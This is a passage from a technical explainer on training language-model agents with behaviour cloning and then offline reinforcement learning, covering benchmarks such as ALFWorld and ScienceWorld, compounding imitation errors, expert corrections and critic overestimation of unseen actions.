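# Behaviour cloning followed by offline reinforcement learning for language-model agents: the two-stage recipe and its failure modes

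## What is the two-stage recipe, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Behaviour cloning followed by offline reinforcement learning is a method for training language-model agents. These are language models that act in an environment over many steps, writing an action as text and reading the resulting observation before writing the next action. In the first stage, the model learns to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. In the second, a reinforcement-learning algorithm uses a fixed dataset of recorded steps and their rewards to shift the model towards actions that turned out well. The model does not practise in the environment while its weights are being updated in either stage.

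Developers use the method to avoid the drawbacks of both imitation alone and live trial and error. Imitation ignores rewards, so the model copies an expert's wasted steps as faithfully as the decisive ones. Trial and error uses rewards, but it needs many attempts, which in some settings are slow, expensive or dangerous.

### An agent and its task

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) presents a text simulation of household chores. It includes the transcript of a game in which the player must find two remote controls and put them in an armchair. The room also holds 21 drawers, five side tables, a sofa, a dresser, a cabinet and a garbage can. The player types a command such as "go to sidetable 2", and the simulator returns a sentence listing what is there. In this game both remote controls are in plain view, and ten commands are enough.

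Now suppose the second remote control is in a closed drawer. The agent carries the first one from a side table to the armchair (four commands). It then checks the dresser, another side table and the sofa without finding the second (three commands). Next it walks to and opens ten drawers, one at a time, and finds the remote control in the tenth (twenty commands). It takes the remote control, walks back and puts it down, finishing the task at step 30. This length is realistic for the benchmark. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a task of the same type that takes 29 steps.

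The text that comes back after each command is the observation. The state, strictly, is the full condition of the room, including the contents of unopened drawers, so the agent cannot see all of it. Researchers therefore usually use the history instead. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, treats the sequence of past observations and actions as the state. Zhen and colleagues give the model a short running summary, because the history grows with every step and each decision then takes more computation. In both cases the state, written $s_t$ for step $t$, is the text the model reads before it acts. That text has to include enough information about earlier steps. After step 15 of the remote-control task, for example, the agent has opened four drawers, and a model that read only the latest observation could not tell which.

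An action $a_t$ is one complete command, however many words it has. The agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ assigns a probability to each possible action in a given state. The reward $r_t$ is a number that the environment assigns to a step. In ALFWorld it is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 at every other step, so a successful 30-step attempt has 29 rewards of 0 and one of 1. A trajectory is the ordered record of observations, actions and rewards from one attempt.

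The return adds up the rewards of an attempt and counts late ones for slightly less:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and Zhen and colleagues set it to 0.99. With steps counted from zero, the ten-command game has a return of about 0.91 and the 30-command game about 0.75. Both games succeed, but the discount mildly favours the shorter one.

### The probability of a text action

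A language model does not pick a command from a menu. It produces a command token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each token has a probability that depends on the state and on the tokens before it. The probability of the whole command is the product, as Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, write it:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(w_i \mid s, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

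Here $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the tokens of action $a$. If a command has eight tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole command has a probability of only 0.43. At 0.99 per token, the probability is 0.92.

The same arithmetic shows why training does not begin with trial and error. Shridhar and colleagues calculated that a model choosing tokens at random would produce a valid ten-token command with probability 7.02 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Their agent, which learned from a reward at the end of each game, made no meaningful progress, so they turned to imitation. A modern pretrained model has a far better chance, but Hu and colleagues still clone first, on the grounds that an untrained agent may write commands that are invalid in the environment or inconsistent with one another.

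In *AgentGym*, Xi, Ding and colleagues (2024) calculate a trajectory's probability by multiplying the probabilities of the agent's outputs over all steps. This product is the trajectory's full probability if the environment always responds to the same action in the same way. Each output's probability is itself a product of token probabilities, so the logarithm of the trajectory's probability is a sum over tokens. Cloning can therefore raise the probability of an entire 30-step demonstration by raising the probability of its tokens one at a time.

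### Q-value, state value and advantage

The second stage needs a measure of how good an action was, and in ALFWorld the reward at that step is nearly always zero. Three quantities fill the gap. The Q-value is the expected future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \;\Big|\; s_t = s,\ a_t = a\Big]$$

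The state value is the expected future reward from state $s$, averaged over the actions the policy might take there:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big]$$

The advantage is the difference between the two, and it measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average in that state:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

After step 28, the first remote control is in the armchair and the agent is holding the second. Suppose that the policy walks to the armchair with probability 0.8 and always succeeds from there. With probability 0.2 it puts the remote control down on the sofa, and from there it recovers in half of the attempts. Without discounting, the Q-values of these two actions are 1 and 0.5, and the state value is 0.9. Putting the remote control on the sofa therefore has an advantage of −0.4, while walking to the armchair has an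 advantage of only +0.1 because the policy already chooses it most of the time.

All three quantities depend on the policy that acts afterwards. Their exact values are unknown, so a learned network called the critic estimates them from logged steps.

### ALFWorld and ScienceWorld

Much of the evidence on the recipe comes from two text environments. ALFWorld has six types of household task: placing an object somewhere; cleaning, heating or cooling an object and then placing it; examining an object under a lamp; and placing two objects of the same kind. Its "seen" test tasks use rooms from the training set with the objects moved, and its "unseen" test tasks use new rooms.

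*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) is harder. It has 30 elementary-school science tasks in ten topics, from boiling a liquid to Mendelian genetics, with 7,200 variations in all. At each step there are about 200,000 possible combinations of actions and objects, though only a few make sense. The agent gets partial credit for intermediate steps. In an example from Zhen and colleagues, it must find a non-living thing and move it to a purple box in the bathroom. It gets 0.08 for opening the bathroom door, 0.17 for going in, 0.50 for focusing on a glass cup, and 0.25 for moving the cup to the box, for a total of 1.

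The table gives the splits and step limit that Zhen and colleagues use, and the average attempt length in Xi and colleagues' data.

| | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 on completion, otherwise 0 | partial credit along the way, up to 1 |
| Training tasks | 3,211 | 1,483 |
| Seen test tasks | 140 | 194 |
| Unseen test tasks | 134 | 211 |
| Average steps per attempt | 13.3 | 19.9 |
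| Step limit in testing | 50 | 50 |

ScienceWorld scores have risen a lot since 2022, when Wang and colleagues' 11-billion-parameter behaviour-cloned model averaged 0.08 out of 1 and a 1.5-million-parameter network trained through live interaction averaged 0.17. Zhen and colleagues applied both stages to an 8-billion-parameter model and report 77.81 out of 100 on unseen ScienceWorld tasks and 97.76% success on unseen ALFWorld tasks. The two sets of ScienceWorld results used different tasks and test rules, so they show a trend but don't measure the size of the gain. ALFWorld scores are now so high that a better method could improve them only slightly.

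### Online and offline, demonstrations and logs

In online reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives rewards, updates its policy, and acts again with the new one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines offline reinforcement learning as using previously collected data without gathering more.

Online practice takes many steps even in small environments. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) compares several online methods. After a warm-up that brought the agents to 27.0% success on ALFWorld and 20.8% on ScienceWorld, the runs it lists took a further 97,000 to 150,000 real steps on ALFWorld and 113,000 to 156,000 on ScienceWorld. A text simulator can run these steps quickly, but simulated physical settings are slower. Shridhar and colleagues ran 6.1 training episodes per second in text and 0.9 in a 3D simulator of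 the same rooms. Mistakes with a real robot, a live website or a patient also have consequences.

The recorded data come in two kinds. The first is demonstrations, which come from an expert and normally succeed. The expert is often a program. The ScienceWorld demonstrations, for example, come from 30 hand-coded solvers that always use the standard method, such as boiling water on a stove rather than over a campfire. The expert can also be a stronger language model, as in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), where a teacher model produces the trajectories for command-line agents.

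Logged attempts of mixed quality come from any person or program that tried the task, and they include failures. In the remote-control task, a poor attempt might open the same three drawers repeatedly until the step limit. Cloning that attempt would teach the model to repeat the mistake, but offline reinforcement learning can use its rewards, all zero, as evidence that those actions don't complete the task.

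The behaviour policy is the policy that produced the logs, and it is often a mixture of several policies. For some of its ALFWorld data, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) pools attempts from three models: a general-purpose model and two successive versions of a trained agent. Cloning trains a policy to imitate this mixture, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a cloned policy cannot easily improve on the behaviour policy. Offline reinforcement learning aims for a policy that performs better than the average of the logged behaviour.

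### The five steps

Hu et al. and Zhen et al. follow nearly the same procedure. Both train agents that split a task into subtasks, but the two-stage recipe does not require this.

1. **Collect demonstrations.** Both groups start from the benchmarks' expert trajectories. A separate language model (GPT-4 for Hu and colleagues, DeepSeek for Zhen and colleagues) then cuts these into subtasks.
2. **Clone them.** Fine-tuning raises the probability of each expert action in the state where the expert took it. Zhen and colleagues make five passes over the data.
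3. **Let the cloned agent make further attempts.** Zhen and colleagues collect about twice as much data as the experts supplied, and about a quarter of the new attempts fail. Hu and colleagues also want variety, and they get it in two ways. They run half-trained versions of the agent, and they clone an agent on one third of the training tasks and record it on the other two thirds.
4. **Label the attempts with rewards.** Each step becomes a record of state, action, reward and next state. The benchmarks supply the rewards automatically. Both groups add a reward of 1 for each completed subtask, so that a long attempt contains more than one signal.
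5. **Train offline on the mixture.** A critic learns to estimate values from the demonstrations and the new attempts together, and the policy then repeats its cloning with more weight on actions of high estimated advantage. Zhen and colleagues make three passes, and they update the policy at a tenth of the learning rate they used for cloning.

Collecting the further attempts requires running the agent in the environment, but the gradient updates do not, so "offline" describes only how the weights are updated. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), an offline benchmark built on the strategy game StarCraft II, has a stricter rule. Developers may run an agent in the game to evaluate it, but not to collect training data. The procedures of Hu and colleagues and of Zhen and colleagues would break that rule.

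The two-stage recipe still needs a considerable amount of interaction with the environment. If Zhen and colleagues have one demonstration for each of their 3,211 ALFWorld training tasks, then twice as many attempts at 13.3 steps each come to roughly 85,000 steps, not far below the online runs. The savings come from having one fixed agent produce the whole batch at once. Developers can run the attempts in parallel, inspect them before any training, and reuse them for any number of training runs. An organisation that already has suitable logs can skip the collection.

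### Where the recipe came from

Offline reinforcement learning was developed for problems such as robotics, where live mistakes can do damage, and was later applied to games on a large scale. Mathieu and colleagues trained on about 1.4 million recorded human games of StarCraft II. Their best agents first estimated the players' policy and its value function, then used the values to improve the policy. They won 90% of games against an earlier agent that had only cloned human play. Implicit language Q-learning, a 2023 method, applied offline reinforcement learning to text generation with language models, and both Hu and colleagues and Zhen and colleagues build on it. *KEEPER* (2026), a study of how agents can keep a written memory, adopts Zhen and colleagues' procedure for both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld with a 3-billion-parameter model.

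## What does cloning teach an agent, and where does it stop?

Cloning turns each expert trajectory into a series of prediction exercises. In every exercise the model reads the history up to some step and has to produce the action that the expert took there. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, write the loss for one step as:

$$\ell(\theta; s_t, a_t) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m_t} \log \pi_\theta(a_{t,j} \mid s_t, a_{t,<j})$$

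The expert's action $a_t$ has $m_t$ tokens, where $a_{t,j}$ is the $j$-th token and $a_{t,<j}$ are the tokens before it. The model's weights are $\theta$. An expert token adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the model gives it a probability of 0.1. Training therefore changes the model most where the expert did something the model would rarely have done.

A stored trajectory also contains text that the agent will never have to write, such as the environment's replies. Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, multiply each token's loss by a mask that is 1 inside an action and 0 elsewhere. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, sets the mask to 1 for the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and to 0 for tool results and user or system messages. The environment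 supplies most of the tokens in an agent's training data, so without the mask the model would mainly learn to predict the environment's replies. The masked text stays in the input, so one pass over a 30-step trajectory can train all 30 actions, each with its own history as context.

### What the agent gains

The model learns from these exercises to write valid commands and to follow the conventions of a particular environment. In WebShop, a simulated online shop with over a million real products, one such convention is to click "Next" when the first page of results has nothing suitable.

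*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (Gao, Zou and Marttinen, 2026) separates this kind of knowledge from general ability. The expert was a frozen copy of the 8-billion-parameter model being trained, but it also had access to written guidance on strategies, tool use and common failures. The trained copy learned from the expert's trajectories without seeing the guidance. Its success rate rose from 37.2% to 69.7% on ALFWorld and from 6.6% to 70.2% on WebShop, and its average ALFWorld attempt fell from 30.1 actions to 16.7. The training signal was slightly richer than in plain cloning, because the model matched the expert's probabilities for every possible next token, not just the tokens the expert wrote. Still, the two copies started with identical weights, so the gain must come from what the guidance added to the demonstrations.

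The gain also matters for the second stage, which needs attempts that sometimes succeed. An agent that wins 6.6% of its WebShop attempts produces logs in which almost all rewards are zero, so there is little to distinguish good actions from bad ones. A cloned agent's logs contain a mixture of successes and failures.

### Why one mistake leads to more

The cloning loss averages over states that the expert visited, but at test time the agent visits states that its own actions produce. This mismatch is state distribution shift, which many papers call covariate shift. In the remote-control task, for example, the agent might put the first remote control in a drawer by mistake. If the expert never did this, no demonstration contains a history with the remote control in the wrong place, so the agent's next action is more likely than usual to be wrong. A second mistake takes it further from anything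 in the training data. The text of the first mistake also stays in the history and influences every later action.

If an agent departs from the expert with probability 2% at each step, the chance of a 30-step run without any departure is $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%. The outcome of the other 45% of runs depends on whether the agent can recover. In the worst case, which *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses to build intuition, it never does, and every step from the first error onward is worthless. With an error rate of $\epsilon$, the first error falls on step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and loses $H-t+1$ steps, where $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps in the task. The expected loss for the 30-step task is 7.7 steps, against 0.6 if each error affected only its own step. For a 60-step task it is 25.6, so doubling the horizon more than triples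 the loss.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the general result. In the form that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate, it reads:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + H^2 \epsilon$$

$J$ is the expected total cost of a policy over the task, $\pi^*$ is the expert and $\hat\pi$ is the cloned agent. The agent's regret is the difference between their costs. The result assumes that the cost of each step is between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is the error rate only in states the expert visits. Because the result assumes nothing about how the agent behaves in other states, an error at any of the $H$ steps can raise the cost of up to $H$ steps after it. The bound therefore grows with $H^2$. This is the worst case, but regret does grow with the square of the horizon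 in some problems.

In most environments, mistakes do less damage than that. Ross and colleagues also prove a bound of $J(\pi^*) + uH\epsilon$, which grows only in proportion to the horizon, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Opening an empty drawer in ALFWorld wastes about two commands, so for that mistake $u$ is about 2, and an error rate of 2% over 30 steps adds about 1.2 steps. In WebShop, buying the wrong product ends the attempt, so even an expert could not recover. However, the bound requires a low error rate in the states that the *agent* visits, and cloning only lowers the error rate in the states that the expert visits. The agent may therefore not know how to recover from a mistake even when recovery is possible.

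Later theory qualifies the classical result. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed the logarithmic loss above as a likelihood of whole trajectories, where earlier work had counted errors step by step. They found that for an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, regret need not grow with the horizon if the total reward has a ceiling that does not rise with task length and the model can represent the expert's policy exactly. ALFWorld, with its single reward of 1, meets the first condition. The second is doubtful whenever a small model imitates a much larger one. The result suggests that cloned agents are less likely to fail because of task length itself than because the student cannot match its expert or the expert makes mistakes.

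Language-model agents drift in practice. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, studied agents that fix bugs in software projects, a task that can take 80 turns. They ran two student models that had cloned Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the expert itself, 50 times each on ten problems, and converted the history at every turn into a vector. The distance between the students' vectors and the expert's dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept rising after that. Two groups of the expert's own runs stayed close together throughout. Lauffer reports in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* that the curves for the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter students were very similar, so a larger model did not remove the problem. The measure is imperfect because the distance also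 grows when a student fixes the bug by a different but equally good route.

Gao and colleagues found an earlier, uncorrected error in 83% to 85% of the histories their students produced, compared with 14% to 19% of the expert's. They then restarted several trained agents from the same flawed histories. The agent trained on the expert's histories did much better from a fresh start than one trained entirely on its own contexts, but the two did about equally well from the flawed histories, so the first agent's advantage did not extend to recovering from mistakes.

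*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) notes that the gains from collecting more demonstrations often flatten when the set of training tasks is fixed, since further expert runs never include the agent's own mistakes.

### Cloning ignores rewards

The cloning loss does not include the reward. Li and colleagues show this by writing several training methods as maximising $w(s,a) \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, with a different weight $w$ for each method. Reinforcement learning uses the advantage as the weight, while cloning uses 1 for every action, whether it came from a failed attempt or a successful one.

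More data reduces only part of a cloned policy's shortfall. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, split the shortfall into two parts. One comes from states that the data happen to miss, and it shrinks as the dataset grows. The other comes from how far the people or programs that produced the data fall short of the best possible policy, and adding more of their trajectories does not reduce it.

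Cloning an expert that makes occasional random errors can take many more demonstrations than cloning one that makes none. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study an expert that takes a random action with probability $\eta$. The learner's aim is to match the expert without the noise. If it has only recorded trajectories, the number of demonstrations it needs grows by a factor of $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in the task. For a 30-step task, that factor is about 2 at a noise rate of 2%, 29 at 10% and 1,260 at 20%. If the learner can instead ask the noisy expert what it would do in states the learner itself reaches, the requirement grows only with the square of $H$. The proofs assume that the learner knows the noise rate, which makes its task easier.

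### Cloning only the successes

The simplest fix is to discard failed attempts before cloning, which uses the reward once, as a filter. Lan and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 had supplied all the WebShop demonstrations and most of those for ScienceWorld, and many of them failed. Only 4,106 of 11,338 WebShop attempts succeeded. Training on only the successes raised the win rate from 37.2% to 46.4% on that WebShop dataset and from 53.0% to 61.0% on ScienceWorld. On a smaller WebShop set, where filtering left 1,045 demonstrations, the win rate was 39.6% with or without filtering. Losing two thirds of the data there probably cancelled out the benefit of cleaner demonstrations.

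Results elsewhere are just as uneven. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) trained command-line agents with and without filtering out failed trajectories. On one dataset the scores were 56.4 with filtering and 56.0 without. On a harder one they were 55.4 and 53.2, with the filtered set less than half the size. The first gap is far smaller than the reported spread of about three points, and the second is about as large as its spread. Still, filtering reduced the number of training trajectories without lowering the scores.

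Success is also a coarse test of quality, since an agent can reach the right result by luck. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes agents that train other language models, and compares filtering on outcomes with filtering on the agent's behaviour. The outcome filter alone gave a score of 26.13, the behaviour filter alone 30.66, and the two together 53.29. That is an unusually large effect for a change in data selection.

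The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) points out that filtering for success tends to remove the failed installations, version conflicts and dead-end repairs from which an agent could learn to diagnose problems. Filtering also skews the data towards easy tasks. In WebShop, GPT-4 failed on about 65% of the training tasks, so a model that clones only the successes sees no demonstrations of those tasks.

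Some methods therefore select steps instead of whole attempts. *SWE-Lego* (2026) keeps the expert's mistakes, such as invalid tool calls, in the text that the model reads but sets their loss to zero, so the model learns only the corrections. This added more than two points. In *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (2024), Zhong, Misra and colleagues used a large language model to label which actions in an agent's own attempts were productive, and trained a small model to make the same judgement. The agent then imitated only the actions that the small model judged productive, and it beat cloning on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld.

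### Learning from the expert's failures

Lan and colleagues go further and extract useful actions from GPT-4's failed attempts. They noticed that in WebShop, GPT-4 often made the sensible choice to click "Next" but then failed the task for some other reason. Their cloned agent was trained only on successful attempts, so its data left out these clicks, and it tended to pick an unsuitable product from the first page instead.

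To find such actions, they use the cloned agent as a probe:

1. They clone the successful demonstrations.
2. They pick five evenly spaced states in each expert trajectory and let the agent try to finish the task from each one.
3. Where the agent succeeds from a later state, the expert's actions up to that state can fill in the part of the solution that it lacked. These actions join the training data if the agent has no easier solution.
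4. Where the agent succeeds from one state but fails from the next, the expert probably made a mistake in between. If some attempt succeeds from the later state, the agent trains on the actions that came after the mistake, which teaches it to recover.

The loss is still the ordinary masked cloning loss. The table gives the resulting win rates. "Own successes" means the cloned agent also practised on the training tasks and added its successful attempts to the data.

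| Training data | WebShop, 11,338 demonstrations | WebShop, 2,835 demonstrations | ScienceWorld, 2,120 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations | 37.2% | 39.6% | 53.0% |
| Successful demonstrations | 46.4% | 39.6% | 61.0% |
| Successful demonstrations and own successes | 53.6% | 41.4% | 62.5% |
| The same, plus useful parts of GPT-4's trajectories | 58.4% | 46.8% | 68.5% |
| The same, plus useful parts of GPT-3.5's trajectories | 62.0% | 50.0% | not tested |

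The third and fourth rows are the fair comparison because both agents had six practice attempts per task in each round. Starting some of those attempts from the expert's states added 5 to 6 points. The last row is more surprising because GPT-3.5's trajectories still helped, even though GPT-3.5 is a weaker expert than GPT-4 and won only 23.2% of WebShop tasks. However, the agent that used them also had more practice attempts.

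The method needs an environment that can restart from any saved state. A simulator can do this easily, while a live website or a physical robot usually can't.

### On-policy expert corrections

Restarting from the expert's states still leaves out most of the states the agent reaches on its own. Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2010 called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The developer runs the current agent, asks the expert what it would have done in every state the agent visited, adds the answers to the dataset, and trains again. Lauffer argues that this suits language models poorly because the expert's single-step answers never form a complete attempt that a test could check, and the expert model must process a long history afresh for each answer.

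Lauffer and colleagues changed the procedure so that the student starts the task and the expert takes over at a random turn, up to the 30th. The expert receives the student's history, rewritten in the expert's format, and continues to the end. In one example, the student spends 29 turns looking for a bug in the wrong places, then the expert finds it, writes a patch and tests it. The researchers keep a trajectory only if the patch passes the project's tests. They also drop trajectories that repeat the same action three times in a row or contain 20 or more consecutive file-reading commands. They compute the loss only on the expert's part.

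On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the 32-billion-parameter student solved 31.2% before this training. Training on a further 3,000 full demonstrations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised this to 36.0%. Training instead on 961 corrections and 2,000 demonstrations, nearly the same total, raised it to 40.0%. The mixture also worked better than corrections alone.

Without the mask on the student's part, the 32-billion-parameter model's score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, which wiped out almost the whole benefit of the corrections. Training on the student's own full attempts also made this model much worse, even though every attempt had passed the tests. Lauffer argues that such training reinforces the model's bad habits, since a lucky success can contain plenty of them. Removing the repetition filter lowered this model's score by 3.6 points, although the filter had removed under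 4% of the trajectories. For the 7-billion-parameter model, removing the mask made no difference (17% on a smaller test set in both cases), but removing the repetition filter lowered the score by 6 points.

An agent's own actions can still be useful training data. In Lan and colleagues' WebShop experiments, training on the agent's own successes raised the win rate by 7 points on the larger dataset. But a WebShop demonstration averages 8 steps, while a successful bug fix can take 80 turns, which leaves far more room for wasted or harmful steps that a test of the final patch will miss. Zhong and colleagues also saw gains from imitating the agent's own actions, approved one step at a time, which fits this explanation.

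Later work supports pairing the agent's states with the expert's actions. Gao and colleagues trained agents on all four pairings of student or expert histories with student or expert actions. Student histories with expert actions gave the highest success rate in 10 of 12 settings. Student histories with student actions, where the expert gave guidance on the half-written actions, did worst in all 12. Li and colleagues let student and expert alternate at random within an attempt, with the expert's share falling over time. Their 8-billion-parameter model reached 29.8% on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 points above the best alternative they tried.

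The expert does not have to complete the whole task. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* found that, on command-line tasks, training on three-turn expert continuations beat the best agent trained on full demonstrations, and the expert's output cost 83% less. In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025), the expert replaces only the student's first wrong action, and the student then continues. The paper's analysis shows that worst-case error grows with task length $H$ as $H$ instead of $H^2$.

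All of these corrections depend on an expert that can step in partway through another agent's attempt. A stronger language model can do that. A developer who has only recorded human demonstrations and the cloned agent's own attempts has no such expert, and must learn what follows a mistake from those attempts and their rewards.

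## Why does a learned value function overrate actions the logs never contain?

A developer who has only recorded attempts and their rewards must train the critic on those alone. Q-learning, a standard way to train a critic, goes wrong when the agent cannot try actions out. For each logged step, with state $s$, action $a$, reward $r$ and next state $s'$, it moves the estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards a target:

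$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow it. Because the second term is the critic's own estimate, this is called bootstrapping.

The maximum covers every action $a'$ the agent could take in $s'$, but the log usually contains only one or two of them. Suppose that in the remote-control task every logged attempt that checked the sofa then went to the first drawer. Training has never corrected the critic's estimates for "go to garbagecan 1" or "open cabinet 1" in that state, so the network produces them by generalising from other steps. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called the resulting mistakes extrapolation error. Levine and colleagues point out that only the action can be unfamiliar during training, because the next state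 always comes from the log. Unseen states cause trouble only when the agent runs.

### From random errors to overestimates

Extrapolation errors can be too high or too low, but taking a maximum favours the high ones. Suppose that ten unseen actions are available in $s'$ and that each is truly worth 0.3, because the agent finishes the task 30% of the time whichever it takes. The critic's estimate for each is 0.3 plus random noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. Every estimate is right on average. However, the largest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

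$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big] \approx 0.3 + 1.54 \times 0.2 \approx 0.61$$

The best action is worth 0.3, so the target is about twice as high as it should be. The expected maximum rises to 0.80 with 100 such actions and to 0.95 with 1,000.

*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) isolates this effect by adding zero-mean noise to the Q-values inside the targets. Q-learning settled on values above the true optimum. SARSA, which averages over the policy's next actions instead of taking the maximum, was barely affected because the noise averaged out.

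Bootstrapping then carries the error to earlier steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the logged action that led into $s'$ gets a target of 0.60, although its true value is 0.30. If the critic generalises from this action to ten unseen alternatives in the same state, giving them estimates that average 0.60 with the same noise as before, their expected maximum is 0.91. One step earlier, the logged action's target is 0.90 and the expected maximum over its ten unseen alternatives is 1.21. An ALFWorld attempt can never earn more than 1, so three steps are enough to produce an impossible value. A real network's errors are less regular, since similar actions tend to get similar estimates, but the discount barely shrinks them.

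Overestimating every action in a state by the same amount, say 0.3, does no harm, because the actions keep their order and the agent makes the same choice. *ADDQ* (2025), a paper on reducing overestimation in Q-learning, therefore identifies local differences in overestimation as what to avoid. Offline training creates such differences because it repeatedly adjusts the estimates of logged actions towards targets and never does so for unseen ones.

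### Why offline training does not correct the mistake

In online reinforcement learning, the agent corrects an overestimate by trying the overrated action, receiving less reward than predicted, and learning from the result. Fujimoto and colleagues note that the error may even help by leading the agent to explore. In offline training, the agent never tries the action, so it gets no new data to correct the estimate.

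Fujimoto and colleagues trained two agents at the same time on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Both used the same algorithm and the same records, but only one of them chose the actions in those records. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, they gave the algorithm a million steps from a trained expert. The agent soon chose actions that the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. Expert demonstrations are ideal for cloning, but they contain few alternatives to the expert's choices, so a critic with no safeguard against overrating unseen actions has very little to learn from.

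Replacing the maximum with a learned policy does not solve the problem. Training pushes that policy towards actions with high estimates, so it learns to produce the overrated ones. Levine and colleagues show that when an actor-critic method (one that trains a policy and a critic together) was used on another simulated robot, the policy's return rose and then fell sharply as training went on. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, so ordinary overfitting does not explain it.

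### What text adds to the problem

A text agent has far more unseen actions than a robot or a game player. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained chatbots with a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens. A vocabulary of that size allows about 2.6 × 10³⁴ eight-token commands. Two attempts that differ in one early action also have different histories from then on, so most histories appear in a log only once, with a single action.

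In *CHAI*, Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022) argue that dialogue makes the problem much worse because the critic learns only from replies in the dataset and is unlikely to be accurate for arbitrary strings. They trained a bot to sell items in simulated Craigslist negotiations. Computing a maximum over all possible sentences is infeasible, so they had a fine-tuned language model write five candidate replies for each logged step and took the highest value among those. This keeps nonsense out of the targets. It also lowers the maximum. In the example above, the highest of five estimates averages 0.53, compared with 0.61 for the highest of ten.

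A second difficulty is that the same action can be worded in several ways. The shell commands `ls -la` and `ls -al` do the same thing, but if the log contains only the first, the second is an unseen action. Each extra wording gives the critic another chance to overrate the same decision. Similar wordings can also have different results, since "open drawer 3" may succeed where "open drawer 8" fails. *VerifierQ* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2024) studied models that score the steps of mathematical solutions and found that changing one critical token could give a wrong step a higher score than the correct one. The scoring model in that example had learned from labels for each step, without bootstrapping, so these errors can arise without bootstrapping, although bootstrapping spreads them. The evidence is a case study with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, so it does not show how often this happens.

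Finally, when rewards are sparse, most targets consist only of other estimates. In a successful 30-step ALFWorld attempt, only the last target contains an observed reward, and that reward affects the first step's estimate only after 29 rounds of bootstrapping. Some researchers give a reward of −1 for every step until the task is complete, as Verma, Tec and colleagues (2026) do in *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning*. Every target then includes an observed reward, but before the last step that reward is the same whatever the agent does, so comparing two actions still depends on the estimates.

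### Keeping the policy near the behaviour policy

Offline methods guard against overestimation by keeping the policy close to the one that produced the logs, lowering the values of unseen actions, or leaving unseen actions out of the training targets.

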